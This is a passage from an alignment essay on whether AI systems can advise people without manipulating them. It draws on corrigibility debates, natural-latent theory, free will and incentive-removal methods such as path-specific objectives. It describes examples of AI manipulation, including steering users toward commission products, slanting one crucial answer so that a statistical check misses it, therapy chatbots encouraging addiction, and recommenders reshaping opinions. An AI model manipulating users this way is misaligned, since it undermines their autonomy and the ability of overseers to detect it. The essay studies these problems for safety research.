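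He also pointed out that users often have little idea how they want their values to develop, in which case the AI's own habits would largely determine the result. He asked only that the system be as good at philosophy as at science and persuasion, not that it never make moral mistakes.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Dai agreed more than they had seemed to at first. Christiano accepted that corrigibility alone doesn't solve these problems but considered them much less urgent than corrigibility itself. He suggested that AI may do less to alter people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse than changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion have done over the past few centuries. Dai expected AI to have a larger effect than other changes in communication because most or all conversations between people would eventually pass through it.

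Dai's example involves bad advice, but not obviously manipulation. A doctor who sincerely explains an outdated theory misleads the patient without manipulating them. If honest mistakes don't count as manipulation, a system can avoid manipulating people without knowing what they should value. But the rule then protects people less than Armstrong wanted, since they could still end up with values they had no good reason to adopt. If we instead count every harmful change of values as manipulation, the system does need to know which changes are harmful, but only because we defined manipulation that way.

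### Why the system said it

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought Armstrong had assumed that a safety property must be about outcomes. As Shah understood Christiano, corrigibility is also about the motives behind an AI's actions. On this view, the valet may teach the billionaire about charities in almost any of the ways Armstrong lists, as long as he has no ulterior motive.

In Shah's example, two valets each advise a billionaire to consider charities' administrative costs. It is unacceptable for a valet to do this because it makes the charities easier for the valet to evaluate, but acceptable if he has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal and expects him to care about waste. Ideally, Shah adds, the valet would describe all the approaches that might convince the billionaire and ask him which he would endorse.

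The good valet needs to know that his employer is frugal, but not what his employer should value after perfect reflection, so Shah's account requires much less knowledge than Armstrong's. Shah's account also explains why the prosecutor's conduct seems objectionable even though the judge knows everything the prosecutor has done.

Shah admits that we have no good definition of an AI's motives and no good way to test for bad ones, though he thinks both problems look tractable. In the charity example, both valets say the same words to the same man, so we could not tell them apart from that conversation alone. A test would have to compare what they say to an employer who is generous and careless with money. The self-serving valet would still recommend looking at administrative costs, while the helpful one would probably suggest something else.

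### Whether the result depends on the listener

A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* turns this idea into a general criterion. If an AI wants a world full of pink ponies and is good at persuasion, everyone who talks to it will end up wanting pink ponies, even people who hate horses. We can predict what each person will conclude without knowing anything about them, which we could not do if the AI gave honest advice.

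In a simple version, we could keep the AI system fixed, vary the listener's values, and measure how much the final decision changes. If it hardly changes, the system is imposing its own choice. This would appeal to a developer because it requires simulated listeners with different values, but no judgment about which values are correct.

But the criterion wrongly condemns some good advice. A good mathematics teacher brings every pupil to the same answer, and everyone who hears that a shop is closed will stop planning to go there. The commenter acknowledges that intelligent people should sometimes converge on the same conclusion if they get enough helpful advice. We could exempt convergence on true beliefs, but then the test would need an independent way to tell which beliefs are true, and we do not have one for the disputed questions where manipulation would do the most harm.

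It also misses manipulation that adapts to its victim. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged drinkers to drink and gamblers to gamble, so the results depended on the client. In the commenter's example, an AI lets people choose between pink ponies and magenta mermaids by their reactions, then manipulates them in the opposite direction. The result depends a little on the listener, but the AI is still manipulating them. To exclude such cases, we would have to require the outcome to agree with the listener's considered values, not just vary with their reactions or weaknesses. A system would then need to know which of a person's desires reflect those values. The craving of a gambler who wants to quit is a weakness, but a taste for risk in someone who enjoys an occasional bet may not be.

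### Changing plans and changing values

Harms's stopgap, a penalty for changing the user's values, would also reduce what a system must know. In his reply to Byrnes, he said it should protect only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and leave an AI free to change their plans. An AI may tell Harms that the shop is closed so that he stays at home, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He makes an exception for stories that counteract some other pressure and so keep his values closer to what they would have been.

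Harms explains the distinction by dividing the mind's planning system into a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that rates how desirable different outcomes are. He was once driving home through a small town when he learned that an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. The news corrected his model of the world and changed his route, but it didn't change how he rated the outcomes, because reaching the town had mattered to him only as a means of getting home.

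The distinction works well in many everyday cases, such as closed shops and roads, but it is harder to apply to the pigs. Suppose that someone already objects to suffering wherever it occurs but has never thought that pigs could suffer much. Accurate information about pigs would correct that belief, and a change of diet would be a change of plan. If someone else knows all the facts but has never cared, and a vivid story makes them care, their terminal values have changed. The two people might hear the same story and change their diets in the same way. To tell the cases apart, a system must know how each person's desires fit together, although it doesn't need to know which desires are right.

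Even a perfect version of the distinction would permit a lot of manipulation. The prosecutor changes only the judge's estimate of the defendant's guilt, not her values, and he does so with true information. A slanted answer that persuades a manager to order a smaller audit also changes the plan but not the manager's goals. Another commenter suggests that a change of plan should not count as manipulation if the AI describes its predictions accurately. This condition would rule out lies but still allow the prosecutor's method, since his information is true.

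The same commenter would require explicit consent for changes to preferences. If an AI could make him enjoy salads more than he now enjoys burgers, with no other effects, he would probably agree, but he would want it to ask first.

### Consent before and approval afterwards

Consent would explain why the phobia patient who asks a therapist to use conditioning has no complaint. A commenter on Byrnes's post goes further and suggests that consent turns what would otherwise be manipulation into guidance, therapy or coaching. People can sometimes work out in advance what they would approve of in hindsight, and consent to it. If so, a system could often find out what would count as manipulation by asking.

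Another commenter objected that quite a few people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them, even excluding organisations that most people would call cults. When someone consents, they predict that they will be glad of the changes, based on their opinion of the therapist's character and ability. They don't agree to regard whatever the therapist does as help.

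This is a good objection to treating consent as sufficient, but later regret doesn't prove that manipulation occurred. A patient may resent a therapist who told them something true and unwelcome. Approval in hindsight is even less reliable, because successful manipulation can produce it. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would, by definition, be very happy about the brainwashing. He therefore thinks we should ideally judge an interaction in advance.

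A user could try to keep a veto instead of consenting once. In the same discussion, a commenter imagines telling an AI to report anything it does that the user might consider manipulative. The AI replies that it likes pink ponies and plans to present possible futures in ways that emphasise how wonderful ponies are. The user can accept this or forbid it. The commenter argues that if the AI never lies, the user can steer away from anything they dislike.

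His opponent expected the AI to influence whether anyone asked the question, or to arrange for somebody more sympathetic to ask it. He also said that he might sincerely consider each step acceptable in the middle of the conversation, even though his present self, judging the whole plan from outside, would regard the sequence as severe manipulation. A veto based on the user's judgement at the time would miss such manipulation.

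Consent reduces how much a system has to know about a person's values, particularly if the person agrees to a specific method for a specific purpose. It works less well when someone asks an AI to help them decide what to value. The billionaire can agree to lessons about charity, but he can't give informed consent to a particular change in his values until he understands the alternatives.

### Goals that are not settled

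Byrnes suggests that people may often have no definite values for a system to know, because human goals are "under-determined and manipulable". He thinks this is why it is so hard to distinguish counsel from manipulation. He also argues that the everyday idea of manipulation relies on mistaken intuitions about free will.

To illustrate the problem, a commenter imagines a busload of strangers on a short trip through Italy. Their translator, who can read their minds, chooses the route. The country is too large for them to see everything, and what they enjoy will depend partly on where they have already been. The commenter doubts that there is one true trip that all the passengers would prefer on reflection.

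The order of true information can have a similar effect. Another commenter imagines an AI that can give someone various experiences that would change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. Each experience has half the effect of the one before, so the first moves the person by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Suppose there are four experiences, two that favour cats and two that favour dogs. We can count movement towards cats as positive:

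| Order | Final change |
|---|---|
| Cat, cat, dog, dog | +9/16 |
| Cat, dog, cat, dog | +5/16 |
| Cat, dog, dog, cat | +3/16 |
| Dog, cat, cat, dog | −3/16 |
| Dog, cat, dog, cat | −5/16 |
| Dog, dog, cat, cat | −9/16 |

The person has the same four experiences in every case, but no order leaves them where they began. If they had no settled view about cats and dogs beforehand, none of the six results is obviously correct, so an AI that judged itself by outcomes would have nothing to aim for.

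But we can still distinguish an AI that picks the order at random from one that picks "cat, cat, dog, dog" because it wants more people to keep cats. With the random order, the average change is zero and the AI hasn't steered the person in either direction. Armstrong similarly thinks that his own partial remedies would, at best, turn an AI's influence into a random walk instead of a process directed at a goal. He presents this as a limitation, and it is one if we want people to reach the right values, but it would be a considerable success if we only want the AI not to choose people's values for them.

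Random selection isn't good advice, because the billionaire wants the valet to teach him what matters in a charity. To be useful, the valet has to decide which considerations are worth the billionaire's time, and he has more room to influence the result if the billionaire's values are unsettled.

One commenter accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks human judgement could draw a good enough one. The commenter expects that people could then get a future they liked a great deal, both before and after it came about, though not the one they wanted most. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift the judgements and culture that this standard depends on. He is mainly concerned with AI systems whose motivation resembles that of the human brain, and he offers no opinion on language models.

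### How much a system has to know

These arguments support three claims about values to different degrees. A system clearly needs some knowledge of a person's values to give useful advice without manipulating them. The valet can't choose relevant photographs without knowing what the will is supposed to reward, and even Christiano's test relies on the user's dislike of hidden influence. A system can do without this knowledge if it discloses everything or chooses at random, but few people have time for full disclosure, and few want random advice.

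The arguments don't establish that a system needs to know nearly all of a person's values to avoid manipulating them. Armstrong's argument for this assumes that the system can lead people almost anywhere by agreeable means, and that it is judged by where they end up. If it is judged instead by whether it chose its words to steer people towards an end of its own, it needs to know much less, although overseers then need a way to find out why it chose those words. How much it needs to know also depends on the task. A system that books train tickets needs to know about price, speed and comfort, while one that advises people for decades on what to care about could do great harm through a small mistake about their values.

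The claim that there is no settled fact to know is convincing only for some questions, such as how the billionaire should weigh animals against health. He may have no fixed view about that and still be certain that he doesn't want to fund a fraud. Where his values are unsettled, Armstrong's standard also has a problem, because no amount of information about the billionaire would let the valet work out which outcome to aim for.

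## Would other minds form the same concept of manipulation?

If some of the billionaire's values are unsettled, his valet can't find the line between advice and manipulation by studying those values more closely. The line might still be easy to learn if it reflects something about how agents influence one another that any capable mind would notice. This would be a special case of the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which very different minds that learn about the same world will end up using roughly the same concepts (Wentworth, AXRP podcast, episode 15, 2022).

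Two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures, a point the philosopher Quine made famous. An AI system might therefore predict people perfectly without anything inside it that corresponds to "manipulation".

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. A latent is something that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations, which they divide into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these observations with different latents. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

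- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough on its own to work out Λ.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, so you can learn it from either one. Once you know it, knowing the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in the other.

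The parts have to be large enough for redundancy to hold. We can tell little about a loaded die's bias from one roll but a lot from 500, so we should divide 1,000 rolls into two parts of 500, not into 1,000 parts.

If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from any latent of Bob's that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent has to account for everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because each part alone is enough to determine it.

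Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice can translate from that latent only if X₁ alone determines hers. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Alice's latent, which satisfies mediation, must also satisfy redundancy to guarantee that she can translate.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, but the theorem still applies, with a small error. In an example from *Natural Latents*, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches will almost always agree unless the coin's chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. If all biases are equally likely, the coin has about a 6 per cent chance of being that close to fair, and knowing the result of one batch leaves roughly 0.06 bits of uncertainty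 about the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

The guarantee does not ensure that Alice and Bob share a concept. If Bob's latent is a complete record of one chunk of gas, Alice can calculate the temperature from it, but Bob may have no separate concept of temperature and may never use it in a decision. And many sets of observations have no natural latent.

### What the parts would be in a case of manipulation

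To apply this theory to manipulation, we have to choose the parts and the latent. We could treat a long series of messages as the parts and the adviser's way of choosing them as the latent.

Suppose an AI assistant recommends one of two phone tariffs, A or B, to each of 1,000 customers. Either it is neutral and recommends each tariff half the time, or it favours A and recommends it 80 per cent of the time. Among the first 500 customers, a neutral assistant will recommend A about 250 times, give or take 11, while one that favours A will recommend it about 400 times, give or take 9. The same is true of the second 500, so we can tell from either half which kind of assistant it is. Once we know that, neither half helps us predict the other. The assistant's leaning is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any learner that fully explains what the two halves have in common must have information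 about it.

But a leaning isn't necessarily manipulation. The assistant might favour A because it earns a commission, or because A is cheaper for 80 per cent of customers. To tell which, a learner also has to observe how much each customer uses the phone. Among 500 customers, B will be cheaper for about 100. An honest assistant will recommend B to all of those 100, while one that pushes A on 80 per cent of people regardless of their usage will recommend A to about 80 of them. The latent is now the assistant's rule for choosing, and a learner can still infer it from either half of the customers.

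This result favours Shah's focus on ulterior motives. It seems that different learners could all find a persistent habit of steering people against their interests. But the example depends on everyone agreeing that the cheaper tariff is better. If the assistant were recommending charities, the observations would not include the customers' interests, and a learner would need some other way to decide which recommendations served those interests.

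It also doesn't work for isolated acts. If an assistant gives honest advice 999 times and slants the one answer that matters most, only the half of the record containing that answer holds evidence of manipulation, so the evidence isn't redundant. A capable manipulator would have good reason to behave this way.

The parts could instead be the features of a single act, such as a false statement, a hidden purpose and pressure on the listener, and the latent would be whether the act is manipulative. This version fails the redundancy condition more badly because these features often occur separately.

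A weaker statistical link between the features may not be enough. A reviewer of an introductory post, also called *Natural Latents*, gave the example that women may be nicer than men on average, but nobody could discover this by meeting one woman and one man. The reviewer therefore suspected that the theory allows only universal generalisations. Larger samples would help with averages, as they do with the die, but they wouldn't help a system classify one particular guilt trip, which it has to do when deciding what to say next.

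### Why a mind made of parts might need the concept

Wentworth gives a different argument in a comment on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Instead of looking for the concept in observations of people, he looks for it in the workings of intelligence:

1. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and passing each to a part of itself.
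2. A part working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over another part and making it work on the same subproblem.
3. If parts did this all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated.
4. So any powerful general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another.

He also guesses, more tentatively, that different minds would converge on one natural solution, and that people may already use it without understanding it. He considers the argument the best reason he knows to think that non-manipulation has a True Name, though he admits that it gives no hint of what the solution is.

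Byrnes replied with an example. He wants to look nice this evening, so he needs to dry his wet sweater within ten minutes, but the only way is to use the dryer on its hottest setting, which would shrink it. The part of his mind working on the drying doesn't resolve this conflict by deleting the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind has no such separate parts. A person looking at a large painting focuses on one area at a time but interprets it in light of the rest. Similarly, Byrnes keeps the evening in mind while he thinks about the dryer, and it still determines which plans appeal to him.

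Wentworth answered that deleting the wish to look nice wouldn't dry the sweater. The danger is that drying it takes up more and more of the person's attention until none is left for the original goal. People often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for, a failure known as "lost purposes". Byrnes agreed that this happens but said that people later notice they have missed their real goal, feel bad and learn to avoid the mistake.

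It is unclear how often people lose track of their purposes. In a discussion of *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky remarked that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. For example, they don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it has sold out. But even if the failure is common, it doesn't clearly support Wentworth's view. If people get by while their subgoals regularly displace their goals, a mind may need only rough protection against this, which need not include a precise concept.

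Another commenter questioned the first step, arguing that the human brain mostly works on one subgoal at a time with nearly all of its higher-level machinery, so there are few parts to manipulate. Language models mostly do the same, although one could start separate agents for separate subgoals. Someone else replied that the argument also applies over time. A person who wants to remember to buy food might influence their future conduct by setting a reminder, but they don't seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. That difference needs an explanation, but dislike of vomiting would explain this case without any concept of self-manipulation.

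### Whether the concept would extend to people

Even if Wentworth is right that every general intelligence has to protect its parts from one another, that protection might be useless for dealing with people. One commenter suggests giving each part a problem that doesn't include the dangerous actions. A part that plans a trip to the shop can choose "turn left at the light" but can't choose to brainwash the rest of the mind into wanting only to go to the shop, so it needs no concept of manipulation. A system that talks to people can't use this method, because it could manipulate them with the same sentences it needs for giving advice.

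A second possibility is that the parts learn to resist attack. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that a part that discovers how to overwrite others may first patch itself and its descendants against the same trick. Strange inputs that hijack a part's reasoning would gradually stop working, and the parts could influence each other only through evidence, competing explanations and open disagreement. A general reasoner would have no reason to make itself immune to these, provided it could detect lies. Counsel would then be whatever still influences a mind after it has fixed its weaknesses. This definition is attractive but hard to apply to people, who can't patch themselves so easily. A system would have to work out which of its arguments would still persuade a person who had none of that person's weaknesses. Another commenter adds that protection may improve faster than attack only above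 some level of intelligence, in which case less intelligent minds would stay vulnerable.

Parts of one mind also usually serve the same overall goal, so a part that sabotages the others harms that goal. But a system and its user may have different goals, and the system might then have no reason to treat the user as it treats its own parts.

Jacob Cannell, who proposed in 2022 that AI systems should aim to empower people, expects powerful systems to acquire a concept of their own empowerment. Byrnes doubts that a system could learn what manipulation is by applying that concept to people. An AI that wants only paperclips will avoid anything that might stop it from wanting them, since there would then be fewer paperclips. People who object to manipulation usually want something more complicated, because they are still working out what they want and care about how that happens. Cannell agrees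 that empowering people isn't the same as not manipulating them, because an AI trying to maximise people's long-term options could find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. He adds that parents face a milder version of this problem with their children.

Harms is hopeful for another reason. He thinks corrigibility is a simple concept and that non-manipulation follows from it. In Wiblin's interview, recorded in October 2025, he describes a corrigible agent as one that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, reports anything that may be going wrong, and keeps them in control. Harms would make corrigibility the agent's only goal, so that no other goal competes with it.

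An agent that kept people fully in control would not manipulate them, but only because being fully in control already means not being manipulated. Harms admits that he can't formally define the difference between manipulation and counsel, though the concept he has in mind may still be easy to learn. According to Wilbin, essentially nobody had tested the proposal, and there were no benchmarks or training runs to learn from.

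### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI system would share our concept of manipulation, even if it understood the world very well. In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, he granted that an AI's concepts might resemble ours where it only has to predict nature. For example, it wouldn't surprise him if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He regards corrigibility and human values as "heavily reflective concepts".

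His example is "easy to understand". Whether a proof or a plan fits that description depends on how human minds work, though people use the phrase as if it described the thing itself. An AI that never experiences effort might have no such concept and might instead sort problems by which method solves them. Manipulation could be similar. Whether a message overwhelms someone's judgement or merely informs it depends on how much that person can remember, which emotions cloud their thinking and how quickly they tire. An AI with perfect memory and no fatigue might not see a rushed decision as a separate kind of event.

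Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But the concept might still be natural for predicting people, in which case any mind that had to predict them could learn it as a fact about them. A biologist can learn which sounds frighten a bat without being able to hear them. People who believe that someone has manipulated them get angry, break off contact and warn their friends, so a system can predict human behaviour better if it knows what people will regard as manipulation.

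This reply is convincing about what a system can learn. Designers may be able to find the human concept inside a system that would never have invented it for its own use. But the system has learned how people apply the word. Where people disagree about whether a guilt trip or a default option is manipulative, it will learn that they disagree, and the facts won't supply a sharper boundary. Having the concept also won't necessarily lead the system to act on it. Yudkowsky separately doubts that training can reliably direct an AI towards a concept its designers choose, even one it clearly has.

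Wentworth also suspects that corrigibility isn't reflective after all. Yudkowsky once hoped that it had a compact core that would be the same for aliens. One way to find that core was to have an AI imagine building another AI, knowing that it might itself make mistakes, and ask how it would want its creation to behave. This thought experiment is highly reflective, but someone might be able to describe the resulting behaviour without mentioning the AI's view of itself. Wentworth suggests that such a description may lie in how people treat instrumental goals, pursuing each one without wrecking the larger plan.

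### Does the concept depend on free will?

Byrnes's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that the human concept of manipulation is coherent. If it isn't, other minds may not share it because they see the world more accurately than we do.

Byrnes begins with how people perceive one another. If you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict the exact movements of their arm, but you can predict that they will take a sip. According to him, the brain represents this unpredictability as something inside the person and treats what they want as having no earlier cause. People then assign responsibility by tracing causes back to somebody's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, Ahmed's action seems to originate with Bob, and Ahmed looks like Bob's instrument. Byrnes thinks this is what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

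In reality, wants have causes too. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food, and upbringing and conversation influence deeper desires. Someone who could see all these causes would find no point at which Ahmed's own will began. Byrnes therefore argues that the better a system can model people, the less sense it can make of a distinction between manipulating them and not. A person balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether the rocks are expressing themselves, and a sufficiently capable AI might come to see people the same way.

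People use the concept in spite of this, and Byrnes considers whether an AI could too. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still plan flights to it at NASA. For that work he would use physics and ignore how the moon looks. An AI that became good at modelling people might similarly stop using its intuitions about free will, and it would then lose the ban on manipulation that depends on them.

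He adds that the concept of manipulation rarely stops people who become good at influencing others. They call what they do inspiration or leadership, and they buy a book titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than one about manipulating people into liking them. An AI could just as easily describe its influence as helpful advice.

Byrnes also says that these intuitions about free will are somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture, though he doesn't claim to understand the alternatives well. If he is right, even humans don't all share the concept of manipulation in this form, but every culture might still distinguish an honest guide from a swindler.

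### Vingean agency

One response is that a concept can depend on limited knowledge and still be rigorous. An observer who knew the speed of every molecule wouldn't need the concept of temperature, yet physicists define it precisely and use it all the time. Perhaps the same is true of agency.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski explored this idea in *Vingean Agency* (2022), building on earlier work by Yudkowsky. Something is a Vingean agent to an observer who can predict the outcome of its actions better than the actions themselves. A commenter gives the example of a car mechanic. You expect the mechanic to open the bonnet and pick up a wrench. You can't say exactly what they will do, but you are fairly confident that the car will work afterwards.

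Byrnes accepts that this idea might be made precise but thinks it solves the wrong problem. Suppose an AI brainwashes him into deeply wanting paperclips and he then thinks of a brilliant plan to make them. An observer could predict the paperclips but not the plan, so Byrnes would still be a Vingean agent. The definition identifies people who are pursuing a goal, whereas manipulation concerns how they came to have it.

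This is a decisive objection to using Vingean agency alone. Demski replied that the idea is more useful when a person considers changes in their own opinions. You may trust the opinions you would form by studying a question for a year, even though you can't predict them exactly, but you wouldn't trust those you would have after a year on heroin. Demski calls the first kind of change legitimate, and he thinks that word is a better guide for AI systems than "manipulation". But he expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. If so, a mind that didn't already know a lot about people would be unlikely to find the boundary by itself.

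### Describing manipulation without free will

Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if everything they do has causes. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives a compatibilist account of manipulation, under which B manipulates A if B gets A to act against A's wishes and in favour of B's. This account works whether wishes are uncaused acts of will or states of the brain, so a better understanding of the brain wouldn't undermine it.

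The distinction can hold even for a completely predictable system. A chess programmer could, in principle, predict every move the program will make. But entering the opponent's real move still informs the program, entering a false one deceives it, and secretly changing the numbers it uses to judge positions tampers with it. We can describe these differences without referring to free will.

Byrnes responds to replies of this kind by saying that a muddled everyday idea can have a precise concept close to it, and that it is pointless to argue over whether the precise concept is what we really meant. He mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a compatibilist notion of free will in a 1984 book, then wrote in a 2015 preface that perhaps he should have abandoned the term. This is a reasonable point about words, but designers need only the precise concept. If one exists, a mind with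 no illusions about free will could find it.

The compatibilist definition isn't quite that neighbour, because it doesn't settle which wishes count. After a successful brainwashing, the victim acts in accordance with his new wishes, so judged by those wishes he hasn't been manipulated. To count the brainwashing as manipulation, the definition has to use the wishes he had before, but then a teacher who gives a bored pupil a love of music also counts as a manipulator. This problem doesn't arise for the chess program, because its programmer can separate its information from its standards. People receive both through conversation, and a true story can change what they know and what they care about at the same time.

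Deception is an easier case because it can be described using only beliefs, preferences and predictions. In another commenter's description, two agents, H and A, have different preferences. A tells H something false or only partly true, which predictably gives H an incorrect belief, and H acts on it in a way that serves A. Byrnes replied that people learn to think about such cases in a culture full of assumptions about free will, even when no single example needs them. That may explain how people acquired the concept, but it isn't a reason to think that a mind without those assumptions couldn't acquire it.

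He then clarified that he hadn't meant the argument about free will as a proof. People agree that socks exist without having a mathematical definition of one, but he wanted readers to accept that manipulation might be different. He bases his pessimism mainly on his review of proposed definitions, none of which solved his problem. Read this way, his argument is a good reason not to assume that a precise concept exists, but it does little to show that there isn't one. The description of deception is a strong candidate for part of such a concept, though it doesn't cover most guilt trips or the prosecutor, whose evidence gives the judge no false beliefs.

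A third reply appeals to evolution. Ahmed's and Bob's brains evolved because they helped their ancestors leave descendants. The commenter says that when people ask whose will caused an action, they are really asking whose attempt to promote their own evolutionary fitness succeeded. On this view, persuading someone to do what is good for them is counsel, even if you also benefit. It is manipulation if the action is bad for them and good for you, and stupidity if it is bad for both of you.

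This may well explain why people care about the distinction, and it suggests that intelligent aliens who evolved in competition with one another would draw a similar one. But it gives strange results as a definition. Harms points out in Wilbin's interview that people use birth control without guilt, although it defeats what evolution selected them for. Explaining contraception to a patient who wants no children may reduce the patient's fitness, but the doctor's advice is not manipulative or stupid. We could replace fitness with the patient's interests, which gives the right answer here, but a learner would then have to know what those interests are, so the definition depends on values again.

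### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds share many concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they heard the word. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI systems, seem to contain many representations that people can interpret. Engineers can successfully graft networks onto one another or merge them. A 2024 investigation by Huh and colleagues also suggests that different networks largely converge on shared internal representations.

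This is good evidence that not every AI system has completely alien concepts, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would form the same concept of manipulation. Yudkowsky already expects agreement on concepts that help to predict nature and disagreement on reflective ones, so broad similarity between networks is compatible with both his view and Wentworth's. Two networks could classify nearly everything in a photograph the same way and still differ on whether a true but frightening message is manipulative.

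Language models have also learned from human writing, which contains many accusations of manipulation. If two models sort messages in the same way, they may both have found a real boundary, or they may both have copied ours. Either could explain why GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful therapy replies in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The difference hardly matters to a developer who only wants a model to understand ordinary cases, but it matters a great deal in cases that nobody has written about, because a copied boundary gives no guidance there.

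An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train several systems with different designs in simulated worlds where agents trade, advise and mislead one another, keeping human writing about manipulation out of the training data. They could then look in each system for a variable that separates manipulation from advice, perhaps with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. They would also have to check whether they could translate one system's variable into another's, and whether the systems agreed about new cases, including true but selective evidence, pressure and default options.

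If the systems agreed on all these cases, that would be strong evidence that manipulation is a natural category. If they agreed about lies but not about pressure or selective truth, deception would be a natural category, but the rest of manipulation probably wouldn't be. If they didn't agree on anything, the result would be harder to interpret, because the simulated world might have been too simple to make the concept useful.

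To test Byrnes's argument, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison as the systems got better at predicting the other agents. If he is right, the boundary should blur or disappear. If it stayed in the same place even when a system could predict its listener almost perfectly, the concept wouldn't depend on ignorance about what causes people's choices.

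## Can manipulation be ruled out by removing the incentive for it?

A system that gains nothing by steering people has little reason to manipulate them, whether or not it has a concept of manipulation. Several researchers have therefore tried to change how developers score a system, so that influencing a person no longer improves its score. If they succeed, designers will only have to name the things the system should have no reason to control, rather than define manipulation and check that the system's concept of it matches theirs.

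### Finding the incentive in a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for such reasons with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in a system's situation. A decision node stands for the system's choice, a utility node for part of its score, and a structure node for any other relevant factor. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

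Suppose the system could choose its effect on one variable, X, separately from its effects on everything else. If that choice would make a difference to its score, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

U is the system's total score, and U(X_d) is the score it would get if X took the value that decision d would give it and everything else stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues also prove a test that requires no numbers. A diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

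In the audit example, the chain is:

system's answer → manager's opinion of the options → manager's instruction → success at the task

Both the opinion and the instruction lie on the chain, so the system may have an incentive to control them. The test doesn't measure how strong that incentive is, and there may be none, for example if the system expects to do equally well with either instruction. But if designers break the chain, they always remove any incentive that was there.

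Everitt and colleagues break such a chain in a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the recommender might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user more predictable. They propose scoring it on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not raise the score, but picking posts that the user likes still would. The method fails if the model's predictions include the effects of earlier posts on the user. To avoid this, designers could train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own.

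The method depends on an accurate diagram. Designers often know part of the diagram because they built the system, but they may not know how a conversation affects a person.

### Scoring every answer as if it were neutral

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it's hard to specify what it should be like and that deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify. Designers then choose a default action and score each real action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default, while everything else responded to the real action. The score of an action a is U(a, Z_ā), where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the state that the delicate variable Z would have reached under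 it.

In the audit, the instruction is the delicate variable and the neutral answer is the default. The calculation therefore assumes that the manager gives the easy instruction 40 per cent of the time, whatever the system says. A slanted answer then scores 0.66, the same as a neutral one, so the system gains nothing by slanting. Once the manager gives the real instruction, the system carries it out as well as it can.

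Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective judges its plans as if the person stayed in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route.

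The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it also means the agent has no incentive to keep the person out of the river or to pull them out. Similarly, when both answers score 0.66, the audit system has no incentive to slant its answer, but it also has no incentive to give a neutral one or to correct a manager who has misunderstood the choice. Designers have to reward good answers separately.

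They also have to estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- simulate how the delicate variable would develop if the system followed a trustworthy default policy
- use a rule for how the variable usually changes by itself
- freeze the variable at its present value

The estimate must not depend on what the system actually does, because that would restore the incentive to manipulate. When decisions have effects over more than one step, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect exactly, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

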